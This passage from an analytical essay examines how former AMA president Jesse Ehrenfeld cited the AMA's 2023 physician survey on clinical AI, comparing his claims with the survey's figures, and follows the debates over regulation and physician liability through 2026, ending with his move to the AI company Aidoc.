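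The AMA also did not ask who should regulate AI in health care. Yesil (2026) reported in *Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* that when a survey asked 335 health professionals this question, 65.4% chose professional medical associations and 29% chose technology companies. The respondents came from a mailing list on health innovation, and 78% worked in the northeastern United States, so the result is at best weak evidence about physicians nationally.

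## How did Ehrenfeld use the findings, and does his argument hold?

Ehrenfeld began using the results the day after the press release appeared, in his closing keynote at a forum on AI in San Diego on December 15, 2023. The forum was held by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), a health-technology association. He made much the same case at the CES technology show in January 2024, at a Stanford University symposium later that year, and in a 2024 essay.

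Ehrenfeld argues roughly that physicians see promise in AI but don't yet trust it. He thinks they will trust it once they can find out how a tool works and how well it performs, once the law is clear that they won't take the blame for its errors, and once physicians help to develop and choose it. He concludes that the government must require all of this because companies and hospitals won't provide all of it voluntarily. The survey is evidence of how physicians feel and what they want, but his conclusion also depends on what companies would do without regulation, and the survey provides no evidence of that.

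### His requests and the AMA's principles

At the HIMSS forum, Robeznieks reported, Ehrenfeld asked policymakers for clear and consistent guidance on safety and performance, progress on paying for valuable AI, and limits on physicians' liability for how AI performs. He also wanted regulators and developers to work together on trust in how AI uses data. In an interview with Healthcare Finance News before the forum, he said that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was no substitute for effective regulation. He wanted governance policies in place before anyone adopted the technology. By that standard the policies were already late, since 38% of the physicians in the AMA's survey were using AI.

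At CES, Ehrenfeld called the results "a bit of a warning to developers and regulators", O'Reilly reports in *What's needed to build physician trust in health care AI*. His main worry there was bias, which developers can introduce unintentionally through training data. The surveyed physicians had ranked bias 14th among 18 requirements for adoption.

The Stanford event was the first symposium of RAISE Health, a university initiative on responsible AI in medicine. Robeznieks's *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes* quotes Ehrenfeld's warning that AI could go "horribly off the rails" without the right conditions on regulation, liability and ethics. He again blamed the failures of electronic health records on their being designed without physicians, and added that start-ups often treat their physician as an afterthought. In his essay for the AMA, he described a "confidence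 gap" that the AMA's new principles were meant to start closing.

The November 2023 principles cover oversight, transparency, disclosure, generative AI, privacy, bias and liability, and include demands about insurers. Most of Ehrenfeld's requests come directly from them. In its announcement, the AMA said the law should require information about how developers design and deploy AI "where possible", and he repeated this in the essay. The AMA also wanted a regulatory framework that would keep unsafe, biased or clinically unproven products off the market.

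The headings did not include payment or physicians' involvement in developing AI, though Ehrenfeld stressed involvement almost everywhere he spoke. The AMA gave involvement more weight in 2024. In a webinar in the AMA's *Advocacy Insights* (2025) series, his successor, Bruce Scott, said that the AMA had made major revisions that year and pushed for physicians to take part in developing AI. Scott said the new policy also emphasized government regulation, because voluntary standards would not be enough. The 2023 principles were less firm on regulation, since they also recognized a role for non-government bodies in oversight.

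The liability principle was also cautious. According to HIT Consultant (2023), the AMA would argue that physicians' liability should be limited and should follow current legal approaches. These aims are hard to reconcile, because current law leaves physicians open to malpractice suits over bad AI advice, and real protection would require changing the law.

### How he quoted the survey

Several of Ehrenfeld's statements differ from what the physicians answered. In the AMA's press release, he said nearly two-thirds of physicians saw an advantage in AI "if key requirements are met". The survey question had no such condition, and physicians rated their requirements separately. Adding the condition turns a finding about the benefits of AI into support for his view that the benefits depend on meeting physicians' requirements.

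Healthcare Finance News paraphrased the same figure differently, reporting that Ehrenfeld said 65% of physicians were enthusiastic about using AI, although only 30% had told the survey they were more excited than concerned.

At CES, Ehrenfeld said that more than 90% of those surveyed "demand" clear information about how AI makes decisions, how well it works, what its limits are and how its makers manage bias. In the AMA's report, at most 78% rated any one kind of information useful. The total passes 90% only if it includes physicians who gave a neutral rating, and they were hardly demanding the information. The AMA's news service published the 90% figure in its article on CES and the 78% figure in its article on the HIMSS forum, apparently without noticing the conflict.

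O'Reilly's article also presents possible damage to the patient-physician relationship as physicians' biggest concern. In the survey, slightly more physicians expected AI to harm privacy than to harm that relationship.

The survey found that 41% of physicians were equally excited and concerned about AI, but at the Stanford symposium Ehrenfeld said that 41% "are equally excited as they are terrified about AI". This is the most colourful of his misquotations and probably the least harmful, since he got the number right and the audience could hear that he was exaggerating. Still, "terrified", unlike "concerned", can't describe a physician who wants to see better evidence before using a tool.

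He also told the Stanford audience that physicians mostly used AI for "unsexy back-end office stuff", such as managing supplies, scheduling and fighting insurers for prior authorization. That resembles the AMA's older figures, but in the 2023 survey the most common use was for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes. Ehrenfeld had been closer to the survey in December, when he told Healthcare Finance News that most use was for clinical documentation.

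This error weakens his case for oversight. A wrong dose in a patient's discharge instructions is more likely to hurt someone than a mistake in a supply order. If physicians were already using AI for care plans, there was more reason for oversight than he told the audience.

The mistakes don't all favour one side, and corrected figures would still show large majorities for transparency and protection from liability. In his essay, Ehrenfeld wrote that 70% saw AI's potential to support diagnosis and efficiency, which is a fair rounding of 72% and 69%. The most serious problem is the condition he added to the two-thirds figure, because listeners would think physicians had endorsed a link that he made himself.

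### Does trust require regulation?

The published 2023 report contains no question on whether the government should regulate AI. It shows that 84% wanted a "trusted entity" to validate tools, but that entity need not be a regulator. Ehrenfeld drew his conclusion before the AMA first asked about oversight, in November 2024.

Ehrenfeld therefore needed another reason to think that voluntary action would fail. He had the history of electronic health records and the complaint that developers disclosed very little about products the FDA did not review. At the HIMSS forum he was less certain that it would fail. He said manufacturers would need to give users an easy way to report problems and get answers. He said this might fall outside the FDA's authority but "could become a market differentiator", meaning companies might do it to win customers.

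Ehrenfeld could have made a better argument for regulation. Competition rewards good information only if the people who need it are also the buyers, but employed physicians often use software their hospital chose. A company with a weak product has little reason to publish its results, and one physician has little power to make it do so. A disclosure law would apply to every vendor, regardless of who had bargaining power.

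In early 2024 the federal health IT office finalized such a rule, the one on electronic health records that the AMA had backed in 2023. In the 2025 webinar, AMA lawyer Shannon Curtis called it the first federal effort to require any transparency from these vendors. The rule covers software that the FDA may never review.

Ehrenfeld's claim that physicians won't adopt AI until the government acts is the weaker part of his argument. Physicians' use of AI nearly doubled between the AMA's 2023 and 2026 surveys, even though federal policy was mostly moving away from what he wanted. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. A year later, the FDA relaxed its requirements for software that advises clinicians, according to *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026). *Doctors argue their role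 in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the question of who would be liable for AI errors remained largely unaddressed.

Physicians evidently adopted AI without waiting for their requirements to be met. Many of the new uses, such as summarizing research, may require less trust than letting software guide treatment, so regulation could still affect whether physicians adopt riskier tools. It could also matter for patients' safety, and more so as adoption speeds up. But the safety argument depends on how often AI tools fail and whether regulation reduces the harm, and a survey of physicians' attitudes can't measure either.

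### Who should answer for an AI error?

By the time Ehrenfeld wrote his essay, the Department of Health and Human Services had finalized its Section 1557 rule, including the part on clinical algorithms, which gave him a federal rule to object to. In a later edition of its principles, the AMA says the rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. Curtis explained that physicians have to look for discriminatory attributes or inputs in an algorithm and then limit the harm as best they can.

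This duty to make an effort is much milder than the sole liability Ehrenfeld had warned about in 2023. He acknowledged in the essay that the final rule was "significantly more permissive" than the proposal. He still objected that it gave physicians new duties and exposed them to penalties, although the law did not require the makers of many tools to disclose their inputs. His complaint is reasonable because a physician can't look for a racial adjustment in a formula that the vendor keeps secret. But it is a better argument for making vendors disclose their inputs than for removing the physician's duty to ask about them.

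The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline physicians, published its own principles in 2024. According to Robeznieks's account of the Stanford event, the federation declared physicians liable for harm caused by algorithm-enabled tools. Ehrenfeld replied in a social media post that accountability should rest with those best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, "such as developers or those mandating physician use of the AI tool". He added that physicians should not be liable when information about a system's quality or safety is "unknown or withheld".

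The dispute is harder to follow because "liability" here can mean a civil rights penalty, a medical board's action against a licence or a malpractice judgment, each imposed by a different authority under different rules. If a legislature made developers pay malpractice damages, a physician could still lose a licence for careless use of AI, and the Section 1557 duties would not change.

Ehrenfeld's general rule, that responsibility should go to whoever can best prevent the harm, is sensible, but it doesn't always favour physicians. A developer can check whether its sepsis alarm was trained on the wrong patients, while a physician can't. If an AI summary leaves out an allergy plainly recorded in the chart, though, the physician may be the last person who could catch the omission, and could do so in a minute.

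His exception for missing information has a similar problem. A physician misled by a vendor deserves protection, but "unknown" would also cover a physician who never asked for the information. In the essay he warned colleagues that using AI without transparency from the developer would probably increase their risk of liability, so he evidently did not think the law already gave them the protection he wanted.

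The AMA also lobbies for physicians, who have an interest in avoiding lawsuits over AI errors. In its 2023 survey, 87% of respondents wanted freedom from liability for those errors. That is good evidence of what physicians want, but it can't show that granting it would be fair to patients.

Developers have the opposite interest. Ehrenfeld told TechNation in 2023 that it was easy to imagine why a manufacturer would like all the liability to fall on the user. He also said many companies and trade associations agreed with him that this would put buyers off, though he named none. Since everyone involved gains by moving liability elsewhere, it is more useful to ask whether an injured patient could still get compensation and whether someone would still have a reason to prevent the next injury.

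*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death lawsuit involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If the law had also shielded the doctors, the family might have had no one to sue.

### The AMA's proposals in 2026

The AMA became much more specific about liability in October 2026, when it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which make a customer cover a vendor's legal losses. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argued that physicians should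 not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control.

In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws making AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product to be responsible for harm caused by the product's errors. In 2023 the AMA had wanted liability to follow current legal approaches, but now it was asking legislatures to change them.

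The insurance requirement partly addresses the worry that patients would go uncompensated, since there would be money to pay a successful claim against a developer. The phrase "as intended" is more troublesome because developers largely decide what their products are intended for. A developer could write instructions saying that a physician must verify every output. A physician who only skimmed the output would then not have used the product as intended and could lose the protection. The Alabama developer escaped liability through similar wording, so legislators would have to limit what developers can put in such instructions.

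The AMA's position on liability also conflicts somewhat with its view of physicians' role. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that kept physicians central to care and made them stewards of responsible AI use. AMA chief executive John Whyte told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop". Owens contrasts this with an opinion article in *JAMA*, the AMA's medical journal. In it, former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues argue that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at many tasks, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse.

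If a physician's review makes AI safer, physicians who skip it should bear some of the responsibility, but if they usually can't catch the errors, there is less reason to insist on the review. The AMA's strongest examples avoid this problem because they involve mistakes that a careful physician could not detect. In one, the software recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician has no way to verify what data it used.

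Other groups want the burden placed elsewhere. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform, because the systems are opaque, which makes it hard for hospitals to find flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk. The AMA has called for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI by the FDA, which sounds close to AdvaMed's position, but since 2023 the AMA has also wanted manufacturers to keep checking products after they go on sale. In August the FDA published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, but it had not settled the matter by November.

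The AMA has also continued to campaign over insurers' use of AI. In June 2026 it adopted policies calling for regular audits of the AI tools insurers use to review care, including a comprehensive review every year.

### Ehrenfeld at Aidoc

In January 2026, about a year and a half after his presidency ended, Ehrenfeld became chief medical officer of Aidoc, one of the companies affected by these rules. Aidoc sells AI that analyses medical scans and alerts clinicians to urgent findings. Aidoc (2026) said its software was in more than 1,600 hospitals and that it had more FDA-cleared products for computer-aided detection than any other company. Aguilar (2026) reported in *He went from AMA to a loaded AI startup*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, that Aidoc had raised about $350 million.

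The FDA's decisions matter a great deal to Aidoc. Axios reported that when Ehrenfeld joined, the company was seeking the agency's breakthrough status for a product that triages several abdominal conditions. In June 2026, the FDA gave that status to another Aidoc tool, which uses generative AI to draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Breakthrough status brings priority review, and the FDA granted it while still working out its approach to generative AI, MedTech Dive noted.

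In Aidoc's announcement, Ehrenfeld presented the job as a continuation of his work for physicians and praised the company for building technology they trust. He mentioned neither liability nor new regulation. Later that month he discussed the FDA's relaxed guidance with Aguilar, a STAT reporter, but Aguilar quotes only one remark, about health care as a whole: "The system is going to implode if we do not reengineer it." That remark is more urgent about change than his Stanford warning, but a single sentence is weak evidence that his views on regulation have shifted.

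Ehrenfeld's job at Aidoc is no reason to discount what he said in 2023 and 2024, when he argued that developers should bear more of the liability. His later views on the FDA deserve more caution, though it isn't clear whether strict reviews help or hurt Aidoc. They take up the company's time and money, but they may also hold back competitors with less experience of getting products cleared.

Ehrenfeld had complained at Stanford that physicians at start-ups often don't drive product development. According to Aidoc's announcement, he will help health systems move from individual AI tools to a broader strategy. That role has more to do with how hospitals adopt AI than with how Aidoc designs it.
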